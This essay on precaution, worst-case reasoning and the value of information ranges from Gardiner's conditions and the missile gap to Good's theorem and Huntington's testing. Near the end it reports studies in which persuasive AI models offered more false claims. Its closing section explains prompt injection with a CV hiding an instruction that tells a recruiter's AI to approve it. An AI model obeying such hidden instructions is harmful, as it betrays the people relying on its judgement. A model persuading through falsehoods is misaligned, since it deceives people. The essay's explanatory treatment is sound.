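Averages can also mislead when a single loss rules out any recovery. Suppose a company can repeat a gamble that doubles its money nine times in ten and otherwise bankrupts it. Each round multiplies its expected wealth by 1.8, so after 20 rounds its expected wealth is over 127,000 times what it started with. But the company has only a 12% chance of surviving that long. The average comes entirely from the cases where it survives and its money has grown about a millionfold.

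Owners who follow expected value should stop early, because the twentieth doubling is worth much less to them than the first. But this reasoning requires them to say how likely bankruptcy is and how bad it would be, and with an untested technology they may not know either.

The risk of irreversible harm can also be a reason to adopt a technology. If a hospital declines a sepsis program that works, a patient may die for lack of an earlier warning, and buying the program later would not undo that death.

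### Gardiner's conditions

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out when it is reasonable to choose by the worst outcome alone. He adapted an argument from John Rawls, who had used maximin to choose principles of justice for people who do not know what place they will have in society. Gardiner thought maximin was reasonable if these conditions hold:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to disregard the ones they have.
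- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes they could hardly accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call Gardiner's paper seminal and report that climate ethicists increasingly rely on a precautionary principle for catastrophes.

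The conditions fit the threat of a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a machine. There are no reliable probabilities for when one will exist, because experts disagree and a government that built one might hide it, as Britain hid its reading of Enigma. An intelligence agency that keeps its old encryption saves only the cost and trouble of replacing it. But an enemy can record the agency's messages now and decrypt them years later, which could expose its informants, a loss it could hardly accept. The threat is realistic because in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for breaking this kind of encryption with a quantum computer.

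Replacing the encryption early is therefore sensible, but the replacement may also be weak. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for the new encryption, in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Engineers can guard against both dangers by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

The hospital's sepsis program meets the conditions much less well. A silent trial can supply many of the missing probabilities. More importantly, the hospital cares a great deal about what it could gain, since the program might save patients' lives. A hidden flaw that let outsiders alter records might be hard to accept, but Gardiner's principle wouldn't support refusing the program for that reason alone.

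*There is no core to precaution* argues, using examples from navigation, that no single rule can capture precaution. A ship's captain might slow down in fog, keep well away from rocks and check the ship's position by two methods, and it would make little sense to rank these precautions from weak to strong. This is a fair objection if Gardiner's rule is meant to cover all precaution. It is a weaker objection to using the conditions to test when someone may reasonably ignore possible gains.

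### Does precaution forbid everything?

The economist John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) argues against maximin with the example of someone in New York who can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, which has a very small chance of ending in a fatal crash. Maximin therefore requires taking the New York job, and the same reasoning would rule out ever crossing a street.

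Gardiner's conditions exclude this example, because accident records give good probabilities and the applicant cares a lot about having a better job. Harsanyi objected more broadly that maximin gives sensible answers only when maximising expected value would give answers about as good. If he was right, maximin does no harm in cases that meet Gardiner's conditions, but meeting them does not show that anyone needs it. A defender of maximin can reply that expected values require probabilities, which are missing in these cases. Harsanyi thought that people could always supply some, so the two sides disagree about whether a best guess is good enough to act on.

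In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein contrasts weak and strong versions of the principle. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein accepts this version as a truism, but a useful one, because nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 poll opposed any costly step against global warming until people were sure it was a problem.

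The Wingspread Statement, which a meeting of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Sunstein argues that strong versions like this give no guidance, because they forbid every option, including doing nothing. Requiring long tests before a drug goes on sale protects people from dangerous drugs but leaves others without drugs that might have saved them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. He thinks the strong principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to mind losses more than missed gains, fear new technologies more than familiar ones, and assume that nature is benign.

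Supporters can point to the rest of the Wingspread wording, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, which also requires an examination of the full range of alternatives. But once officials compare the dangers of every alternative, their decision depends mostly on that comparison and little on the burden of proof. Maximin avoids Sunstein's objection in a different way. It ranks options instead of forbidding every one that might turn out badly, so it always produces a choice, though the choice may be poor. If refusing a drug could lead to more deaths than approving it, maximin favours approval.

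Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, objects that worst-case thinking replaces risk analysis with imagination. He gives four reasons:

- It considers only half of the costs and benefits.
- It demands proof that a nightmare is impossible.
- It can support either side of an argument. If planes fly through volcanic ash, they may crash, but if they stay on the ground, organs may arrive too late for transplants.
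- It directs attention away from what people know and towards what they can imagine.

Sunstein describes an American dispute over lowering the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. The change would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives, which works out to about $40 million per life at the low estimate and under $2 million at the high one. Someone who thinks only about the worst case considers the 112 deaths and ignores the cost of preventing them.

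Schneier defines worst-case thinking as imagining the worst outcome and acting as if it were certain, so most of his criticism applies to believing the worst will happen. It does not apply to a cryptographer who follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since she still has to analyse the cipher in detail. His point that worst cases can support either side is harder to answer, because any rule based on the worst outcome depends on which outcomes people have thought of.

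### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A cautious organisation can give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) proposes such a rule as an alternative to the strong precautionary principle. The rule starts with an option's worst payoff, then adds the gain from each payoff to the next better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. If the weight is the chance itself, the result is the ordinary expected value. Someone who dislikes risk uses a smaller weight, such as the square of the chance.

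Suppose the product has a 0.6 chance of working as claimed, a 0.3 chance of working poorly and a 0.1 chance of hiding a serious flaw. With squared weights, the options score as follows:

- Adopt widely: −200 + 0.9² × 180 + 0.6² × 120 = −11
- Limited pilot: −40 + 0.9² × 30 + 0.6² × 70 = 9.5
- Refuse: 0

Wide adoption had an ordinary expected value of 34 and the pilot had 29, so this degree of caution changes the choice from wide adoption to the pilot. Unlike maximin, the rule still responds to gains. If wide adoption of a working product were worth 200 instead of 100, wide adoption would score about 25 and be the best option again.

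Buchak thinks that many different weights are reasonable, and that attitudes to risk matter most in one-off choices. A hospital that buys 50 minor products can rely on good and bad results partly cancelling out, but a national health service that installs one program everywhere cannot. She argues that people choosing for others whose attitudes to risk they do not know should be as cautious as it is reasonable to be. A hospital would then be more careful with its patients' safety than an investor needs to be with their own money. This presumption is sensible but does not settle which patients to protect, since some face harm from the program and others from its absence. A later paper, *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), argues that dislike of risk is a better basis for precaution than dislike of unknown probabilities.

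The rule needs probabilities, so it does not replace Gardiner's for cases where people have none.

### Which worst cases go on the list

Defenders of the precautionary principle generally agree that a threat must be realistic to count. Otherwise someone could always object that the precaution itself might cause a catastrophe by some far-fetched route. Sunstein assumes that even the strong version of the principle requires a minimum of scientific plausibility. But people can't apply a numerical cut-off, such as ignoring anything less likely than one in a million, when they don't know the probabilities. Instead, they usually ask whether anyone can describe how the harm would come about, or whether something similar has happened before.

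The choice matters a great deal. Suppose the product table had another state, an outbreak of infections in which a warning program would be especially useful. Compared with an ordinary year, the hospital would lose 30 if it had adopted the program widely, 50 if it had run a pilot and 300 if it had refused. These numbers are invented too. The table below gives each option's worst payoff.

| States on the list | Adopt widely | Limited pilot | Refuse | Maximin picks |
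|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | −200 | −40 | 0 | Refuse |
| The original three and an outbreak | −200 | −50 | −300 | Limited pilot |
| The same, without a hidden flaw | −30 | −50 | −300 | Adopt widely |

Someone who can add or remove a state can therefore get any of the three answers without changing the payoffs or assigning any probabilities. A vendor would presumably want the list to include the outbreak, while a rival vendor would want it to include the hidden flaw.

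Planners are more likely to list vivid threats than dull ones. In *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security*, Schneier criticises a US government exercise that asked novelists to imagine terrorist attacks. He argues that more imagination produces more "movie-plot threats" and makes people overestimate the danger. But a list of only dull threats can also leave out the real one. German cryptographers knew that Enigma was breakable in principle but thought the work would take more effort than any enemy would spend, and Britain built machines to do it.

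Deciding which worst cases are plausible enough to plan for always takes judgement, but some procedures make that judgement harder to abuse. People can agree on a standard of plausibility before they discuss particular threats, and apply it equally to the harms of acting and of refusing to act. They can also ask for a step-by-step account of how each harm would happen, which others can check.

### The missile gap

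From 1957 to 1961, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. It had tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a similar rocket that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by claiming in November 1959 that one factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. This claim was easy to make, and outsiders could not check it.

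US intelligence agencies issued a series of secret forecasts, called National Intelligence Estimates, which the government has since declassified:

| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 (NIE 11-5-58) | Could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 (NIE 11-8-59) | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 (NIE 11-8-61) | 50 to 100 launchers in mid-1961 |
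| September 1961 (NIE 11-8/1-61) | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build, but they were easy to read as a forecast of what it would build. The first Soviet missile was so cumbersome that the Soviets deployed very few and worked on a better one. Historians now often estimate that about four were on operational launchers in 1961.

American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding large numbers of missile sites. They had covered too little of the country to rule out sites elsewhere, and the flights stopped after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960. Three months later a Corona satellite returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961, analysts had searched enough of the likely areas to cut their estimate sharply. Air Force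 intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. The Air Force had a stake in a high figure because it would operate most of the new American missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, had tended to favour low figures.

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and sped up American missile programmes soon after taking office. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. In a 1967 speech, Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, said that with more accurate information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. He added that the Soviet build-up of the 1960s was partly a reaction to the American one. It is unclear how much of the spending the estimates caused, because the government kept building after September 1961, by which time it knew that the gap favoured the United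 States. Congress, the armed services and manufacturers had other reasons to want more missiles.

Some of the response would have been sensible however many missiles the Soviet Union had. Missiles on submarines are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, whether the attacker has 10 missiles or 500, so they protected the country even if the highest estimate was wrong. Matching the estimated Soviet force missile for missile made sense only if the estimate was right.

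### Can companies exploit hidden weaknesses in human minds?

In 2023, writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two online discussion sites, argued that people should prepare for a more unusual threat. They compared weaknesses in the human mind to *zero-days*, software vulnerabilities that attackers can use before the developer knows about them. In outline, the argument runs like this:

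- Evolution left the mind with weaknesses that nobody has catalogued.
- Automated experiments can find them without a theory of psychology. A program tries many combinations of posts on many users, measures what they do, and repeats whatever works.
- Only a few technology companies and intelligence agencies have enough data to do this.
- They have strong reasons to use such methods and to hide them, so they may be doing so already.

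The main example was the "clown attack", which makes people avoid an idea by having foolish or disreputable people promote it. One writer was more than 90% confident that people are highly vulnerable to this, and about 70% confident that governments do it deliberately. The writer also thought that people working on AI safety were likely targets, and that anyone who claims human minds are safe should bear the burden of proof.

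Commenters answered that targeted advertising is still poor, although companies could make a fortune by improving it. One complained that YouTube had not worked out that he was not a Christian. Others doubted the comparison with software, because a zero-day can give an attacker complete control of a computer, whereas junk food, which exploits human appetites in a comparable way, might make someone eat 5% more. They added that using disreputable people to discredit an idea is a very old tactic, and that psychologists had failed to replicate many experiments on steering behaviour with subtle cues.

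Defenders of the argument replied that religions and political parties already lead people to act against their own interests, so large effects are possible without any secret technique. That is true, but it also suggests that no secret technique is needed to explain what people do. The defenders also suggested that companies keep their advertisements clumsy on purpose, because uncannily accurate ones would drive users away. If so, clumsy advertisements are equally likely whether or not a company has the hidden ability, and advertising can't provide evidence for or against it. The main proponent later conceded that such human weaknesses are much less reliable than software zero-days and that "zero-day" had been a poor choice of word.

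Experiments support parts of the argument. For one week in 2012, Facebook ran a covert experiment of the kind the argument describes, changing how many emotional posts 689,003 users saw. The company published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, but the difference was only about 0.1 percentage points.

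Better targeting can help more than that, but few people respond to advertisements in the first place. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz and colleagues matched advertisements to personality traits they had inferred from people's Facebook "likes", which raised purchases by up to about 50%. But one of their campaigns, for beauty products, reached 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, boasted of its psychological profiles and obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. It was less sophisticated than its salesmen or critics had suggested. Britain's data regulator investigated the company and reported in 2020 that it had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology.

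AI has since made persuasion considerably stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. These results make it hard to argue that skilled humans set the limit on persuasion. But persuading someone in a conversation is different from controlling them through a weakness they can't notice, and an AI could be three times as effective as a canvasser even if most people gave it nothing.

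In an earlier study by the same lead author, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and better instructions made it up to 27% more effective, while tailoring the conversation to the individual mattered less. The most persuasive models tended to offer more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. The weaker effect of tailoring counts against the premise that only companies with huge stores of personal data can persuade people this way. The danger is therefore more widespread, since anyone who can train or instruct a language model could use the same methods.

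None of this rules out a secret, much stronger technique. But Schneier objects to asking others to prove that no such technique exists, and that standard would justify believing in any hidden power someone could describe. The evidence supports taking ordinary manipulation seriously and giving hidden mind control a low probability, though nobody has a good way to estimate how low.

### Precautions that do not depend on the answer

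Gardiner's conditions help here because they apply to each precaution separately. Most people could hardly accept losing control of their own judgement, and they can't reliably estimate how likely it is. Whether they care about what they would give up depends on the precaution. They give up almost nothing by covering a laptop camera, but they might lose their jobs if they abandoned every connected device.

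Many precautions also have ordinary benefits. A precaution with cost *c* and ordinary benefit *b* is worth taking if *b* + *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of hidden manipulation and *L* is the loss the precaution would prevent if there were manipulation. Equivalently, *p* must exceed (*c* − *b*)/*L*. If the ordinary benefit alone exceeds the cost, the precaution is worth taking whatever the value of *p*. The table uses invented values and sets *L* at 1,000.

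| Precaution | Cost | Ordinary benefit | Chance of hidden manipulation that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the laptop camera | 1 | 3 | Any, even zero |
| Wait a day before a large donation or purchase | 2 | 5 | Any, even zero |
| Leave social media entirely | 60 | 40 | Above 2% |
| Give up all devices with sensors | 300 | 20 | Above 28% |

A camera cover protects against common spyware and embarrassing video calls. Waiting a day lets people check what a salesman, a swindler or a chatbot has told them. Judging an idea by the arguments for it instead of by the people who hold it counters clown attacks, and is good practice even if no government has ever used them. People who handle secrets can keep phones out of confidential meetings, since ordinary spies also use microphones.

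Whether to leave social media is harder to decide. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. The participants became slightly happier and less polarised in their views, but knew less about the news. Many people could get much of the benefit by spending less time on algorithmic feeds.

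The forum posts also recommended reading printed books instead of electronic ones and keeping smart devices out of the bedroom. Some people would enjoy both changes anyway. The case for more drastic steps depends much more on whether the disputed claim is true. These steps also have an easily overlooked drawback, because someone who gives up every connected device loses easy contact with people who might talk them out of a mistaken fear.

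## Why look for a weakness that no one can fix

Anyone seriously considering giving up every device with sensors would want to know more about the chance of hidden manipulation. An obvious objection is that researching it would be pointless, because nobody could repair a weakness in the human mind even if researchers found one. The same objection applies to a machine flaw that engineers do not know how to remove, or to a flaw in a machine whose maker has gone out of business.

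The argument for looking anyway is short:

1. The weakness may exist whether or not anyone looks for it.
2. People who know of a weakness can do other things besides repairing it, and some of these would leave them better off.
3. Some of these steps cost too much to take unless there is good evidence that the weakness exists.
4. So looking can pay even if no fix is available.

The first premise is hard to doubt for software. Schneier writes in *The Ethics of Vulnerability Research* that vulnerabilities lie dormant until someone discovers them, and that most never show up in normal operation. Years of smooth running are therefore poor evidence that a program has no vulnerabilities. Schneier accepts that each discovery adds to the risk, but he thinks that searching gives people a more realistic idea of how good their security is. The premise can fail if the search does damage, as when an inspector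 breaks an instrument's seal to check whether it is sound.

Looking for a weakness that no one can fix can be worthwhile, depending on the downsides of the search, including any help it gives attackers, and on what people would do with the result.

### What people can do without a fix

People who learn of a weakness that they cannot remove can:

- withdraw the product or replace it with another;
- isolate it, for instance by disconnecting it from the internet;
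- limit it to tasks in which the weakness can do little harm;
- watch for signs that someone is exploiting it;
- warn the people who use it;
- pay for research into a fix;
- stop building products that have the same weakness.

Hospitals had to do several of these things in 2015. The US Food and Drug Administration warned them that an intruder on a hospital's network could take control of the Symbiq, a pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein, and change the dose. The agency knew of no case where this had happened. It urged hospitals to switch to other pumps and, in the meantime, to disconnect the Symbiq from their networks.

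Not everyone can afford to stop using a flawed product. In early 2014, home and office routers made by Linksys were being infected by a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to another. *Patching is Not Security*, from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, describes how Linksys published instructions for reducing the threat and reportedly promised a repair within weeks, but had not released one three months later. Some users bought routers from other makers. Smaller users might keep a compromised router because it did them no obvious harm, and others might not know about the problem or think that Linksys had solved it. Discovering the weakness was therefore worth more to a company that could afford new equipment than to a household that could not.

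Developing a fix can take decades, so it helps to learn of the weakness early. When Shor published his code-breaking method in 1994, no quantum computer existed to run it, and experts had not agreed on a replacement for the encryption it threatened. The US standards agency, NIST, issued its first standards for replacements in 2024. Mathematicians would have had little reason to develop replacements if they had put off looking for the weakness until they knew how to fix it.

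### What a search is worth

The *value of information* is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if people learn something before they make it. For example, suppose the organisation in the illustrative product table now puts the probability that the product works as claimed at 0.6, that it works poorly at 0.2, and that it hides a serious flaw at 0.2. Wide adoption then has an expected value of 60 − 4 − 40 = 16, the pilot 36 − 2 − 8 = 26, and refusal 0. Without more information, the pilot is the best choice.

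Now suppose that experts can search for the hidden flaw and are certain to find it if it is there, but nobody can remove it. There is a 0.2 probability that they find it, in which case the organisation refuses the product and gets 0. Otherwise, the organisation adopts the product widely and gets 100 if it works as claimed or −20 if it works poorly. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 56 with the search and 26 without it, so the organisation should be willing to pay up to 30 for the search.

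Of the 30, 22 comes from the confidence to adopt a sound product widely, and 8 comes from refusing a flawed product instead of piloting it. People who think of a search only as a way of finding trouble may overlook the first benefit.

A repair would make the search more valuable, but the search is worthwhile without one. If engineers could make a flawed product work as claimed at no cost, the expected value with the search would be 76 and the search would be worth 50. Without any repair, the search is still worth 30, or three fifths as much.

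Real searches miss flaws and raise false alarms. The next table assumes that the organisation makes the best choice after each result.

| Search | Expected value with the search | What the search is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every flaw | 56 | 30 |
| Finds 70% of flaws, no false alarms | 44 | 18 |
| Finds 70% of flaws, false alarms on 10% of products without one | 38.4 | 12.4 |
| Finds 20% of flaws, no false alarms | 27.6 | 1.6 |

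If the search that detects 70% of flaws finds nothing, the chance of a hidden flaw is 0.06/0.86, or about 7%, which is low enough to make wide adoption the best choice. If a search that detects less than about 31% of flaws finds nothing, the risk is still too high for wide adoption, and the organisation should still run the pilot. Such a search helps only in the rare cases where it finds something.

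A search is worth most to people who are in real doubt. If the chance of a flaw were 1%, and the proportion of working to poor products stayed the same, the organisation would adopt the product widely without a search, and a perfect search would be worth only 2. If the chance were 95%, the organisation would refuse the product without a search, and a perfect search would be worth 3.5.

If a government has ordered a hospital to install the program everywhere, searching for the flaw is worth nothing, because the expected value is 16 whether or not the hospital knows about the flaw. But few orders settle every detail. Suppose the hospital may disconnect the program from outside networks, which makes it less useful and gives payoffs of 50, −30 and −60 in the three states. Disconnecting it without a search has an expected value of only 12, so the hospital would leave it connected. A perfect search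 would let the hospital disconnect the program only if it is flawed, which raises the expected value to 44, so the search is worth 28. Before abandoning a search because a decision has already been made, people should therefore check whether any part of the decision is still open.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that, under certain assumptions, free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Utility here means payoffs on a single scale, as in the product table. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Savage had proved a form of the theorem in 1954, and that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched one in unpublished notes in the 1920s.

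The product example contains the main step of the proof. The table below divides each option's expected value into the part from cases where a perfect search finds a flaw and the part from cases where it does not.

| Option | Search finds a flaw | Search finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt widely | −40 | 56 | 16 |
| Limited pilot | −8 | 34 | 26 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a search, the organisation must choose one row, and the best row totals 26. With a search, it can choose the best figure in each column, which gives 0 + 56 = 56. Choosing by column can never give a lower total than the best row, because that row's figures are still available.

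To put this generally, let f(j, k) be the probability of result k multiplied by the expected payoff of option j given that result. Let j₀ be the best option without the evidence. For every result k, the largest f(j, k) is at least f(j₀, k). Adding up over all the results gives:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ Σₖ f(j₀, k) = maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the expected value of deciding after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the expected value of deciding without it. They are equal exactly when j₀ would still be a best choice after every possible result, so evidence that cannot change a choice has no value for that choice.

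The theorem is about averages, so evidence can still lead to a worse outcome in a particular case. With the search that finds 70% of flaws, there is a 6% chance that the product has a flaw and the search misses it. In that case, the organisation adopts the product widely and loses 200, whereas a pilot would have lost 40.

Good's proof relies on several assumptions:

- *The evidence is free.* It costs nothing to obtain, and having it does not change any payoff. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of someone about to read *Murder on the Orient Express* who hears who the murderer is. The information is true and costs no money, but it spoils the book.
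- *Looking does not change the facts or the options.* Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He assures Abbott that it is dry, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure.
- *People know that they will use the evidence well.* They have a single probability for each state, they will revise it by Bayes' rule, and they will then choose the option with the highest expected value.

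Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" because these assumptions can fail. Of these, organisations probably break the last most often. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that rationality can require people to turn down free and relevant evidence when they are not sure they will revise their beliefs correctly.

Suppose a manager expects colleagues to treat any clean result as proof that the product is sound. After a search that finds 20% of flaws, they would adopt the product widely unless the search had found something, for an expected value of 24. Running the pilot without a search would have an expected value of 26, and using the same search properly would raise that by 1.6. Before the search, the manager could ask colleagues to agree in writing on what they will do after each result, which takes little effort and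 removes much of the danger.

### When evidence widens the range

Good's theorem can also fail for people who use a set of priors instead of a single one. Bradley and Steele illustrate this with two urns of ten marbles each. Of the 20 marbles, 10 are black and 10 are white, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from, and someone offers a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the colors are divided, the chance of black is 50%, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

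Before betting, a person can find out for free which urn the coin selected. Either urn may hold any mixture, so whichever one it is, the chance of black could then be anything from 0 to 100%. The person has replaced an exact probability with the widest possible range. This is called *dilation*, and *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) investigates when it occurs.

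Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is to choose the option with the highest worst-case expected value. Someone who follows it would accept the bet before learning which urn it is but decline it afterwards, because the worst-case expected value is then −1. If they foresee this, they will value learning at 0 and not learning at 1, so they will pay any amount below 1 to stay ignorant. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld had described similar cases in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008).

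The same thing can happen with the product. Suppose everyone accepts the probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the organisation is about to run the pilot, which is worth 26, when an anonymous informant offers to tell them whether the product has a hidden flaw. The evidence allows the informant to be right anywhere from never to always. If the informant reports a flaw, the probability of one could be anywhere from 0 to 1, because an informant who is always right has confirmed it and one who is always wrong has excluded it. If the informant reports no flaw, the range is again 0 to 1. Either way, the pilot's worst expected value is −40, so the organisation refuses the product. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, it should therefore pay up to 26 to avoid hearing from the informant.

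This difficulty comes from evidence that nobody knows how to interpret, so a search with known accuracy need not cause it. In the earlier example, where the probability of a flaw ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, the pilot had the best worst-case expected value, 23. A perfect search for the flaw would raise that worst-case value to 53, so even the most cautious member of the organisation should want it. Seeking evidence on how reliable an informant or a testing method is may therefore be more useful than collecting more reports or test results from them.

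Bradley and Steele defend sets of priors, but they blame Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for the odd result. They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every probability in the set. Under this rule people may always accept free evidence. The proof applies Good's theorem to each probability separately. The choices that are best under any one of them after each result remain permissible, so accepting the evidence could turn out at least as well as refusing it. But the rule also sometimes permits people to pay for ignorance, and Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets of priors avoids this entirely. Someone who finds paying for ignorance absurd might take that as a reason to use a single probability instead, which Bradley and Steele would accept only as a last resort.

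Like Mogensen and Thorstad, they compare a set of priors to a committee. Each member would want to know which urn it is if that member could then decide alone whether to bet. But no member controls what the committee will do, and if they expect it to become deadlocked or overcautious once it knows, they can all agree that it is better off not knowing. This may be more than a metaphor, since hospital boards and government departments are committees. One remedy is to commit to an option first, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the sirens. For example, an organisation can listen to the informant without harm if it has already signed the contract for the pilot.

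### Why doctors ask for a treatment first

Medicine has a long tradition of not looking for what it cannot treat. In 1968 J. M. G. Wilson and Gunnar Jungner set out ten principles for the World Health Organization on screening, which means testing people who have no symptoms. Health services still use versions of these principles. Wilson and Jungner wanted the disease to be an important problem with a recognisable early stage, and the test to be suitable and acceptable to the public. They also required an accepted treatment for the patients found by screening, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. They wanted to bring people with undetected disease to treatment without harming people who did not need it.

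The arithmetic of rare diseases supports their caution. In an invented example, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a health service tests 100,000 people, most of whom did not ask for the test, it finds 90 who have the disease and alarms about 5,000 who do not. If doctors can treat the disease, the 90 may gain enough to justify the worry and further tests for the 5,000. If doctors cannot treat it, the 5,000 bear much the same burden while the 90 gain only early notice.

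Wilson and Jungner required that doctors be able to do something useful with a result, which mostly agrees with the argument for searching without a fix, even though the two seem to conflict. For a disease, something useful usually means treatment. For a product it can mean withdrawal, since a hospital can stop using a pump that no one can fix. The hospital under orders to install the program is the closest match to an untreatable disease. A search was worth nothing there because the hospital had to install the program whatever the result.

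Screening also violates Good's assumption that evidence is free. A frightening result is itself harmful, and a false alarm may lead to a biopsy or an operation. Searching a technology for flaws does similar harm if it makes people abandon a sound product. In the product example, false alarms on 10% of products without a flaw reduced the value of the search from 18 to 12.4. If false alarms were more common or more harmful, the search might not be worth running even if it were free.

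### Testing for Huntington's disease

Doctors offer some tests for conditions they cannot cure to people who ask for them. One such condition is Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that gradually damages the brain and affects movement, thinking and behaviour. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A blood test can show years before any symptoms whether a person will develop the disease, but not when or how.

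Most people at risk of Huntington's disease do not take the test for it. *Huntington's disease*, a British primer for physicians, puts the share who ask for the test at under 20% and attributes this mainly to the lack of a treatment that would slow the disease. *It's being part of the big picture* gives a range of 15 to 26%. Since some people still take the test, a fix cannot be the only thing that makes information useful.

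*1993–2014*, a study of a genetics clinic in Genoa, asked 120 applicants for their reasons:

| Reason for taking the test | Share of applicants |
|---|---|
| Needing to know | 65% |
| Informing their children | 48% |
| Planning the future | 43% |
| Planning a family | 42% |

Three of these reasons involve decisions, whether one's own or other people's, that do not depend on a cure. The most common reason may not involve a decision at all. Some people find uncertainty hard to live with, and relief from it benefits them even if they do nothing differently. Good's theorem does not count this benefit, just as it does not count the harm of spoiling a novel for its reader.

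Applicants' main reason against the test was that a bad result would be hard to accept. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* adds worries about the effect on children, and a decision not to know. According to the British primer, a positive result can also affect relatives who have chosen not to be tested, and insurers may ask for the result if someone wants more than £500,000 of cover.

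These figures come from people who had already approached a clinic, and 50 of the 120 did not complete its procedure. People who never apply may have different reasons. *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* points out that researchers know less about them because they may have little contact with health services, so it is hard to tell whether people who decline the test are better or worse off for it.

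People who take the test for Huntington's disease often act on the result. *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care* cites research by Decruyenaere and colleagues on people who had learned that they carried the gene. More than half chose to have children with the help of prenatal or embryo testing, and 35% decided to have no more children. This is good evidence that information can change important choices even without a cure, though the test may not have caused all of the changes, since some of these people might have made the same choices because they were at risk.

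Medicine treats a programme that tests everyone differently from a test that one person requests after counselling. A hospital that commissions a search of its own software resembles the person who requests a test, because it can consider beforehand what it would do with each result. It also has less reason than a patient to avoid bad news, since software can be replaced and its board members would not be learning that they have a fatal illness. Managers may still prefer not to know, because a court could later ask why they knew about a flaw and did nothing, but avoiding the search to protect themselves leaves patients at risk.

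### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, is a current example of a weakness with no complete fix. A job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve the application. The danger is greater if the system can also send messages, spend money or change records, because hidden instructions may cause it to do those things.

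*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C and published in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. David C is technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security. In the older attack, SQL injection, people typed commands into a web form and the database carried them out. Engineers found a real fix, which is to send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the text as a command.

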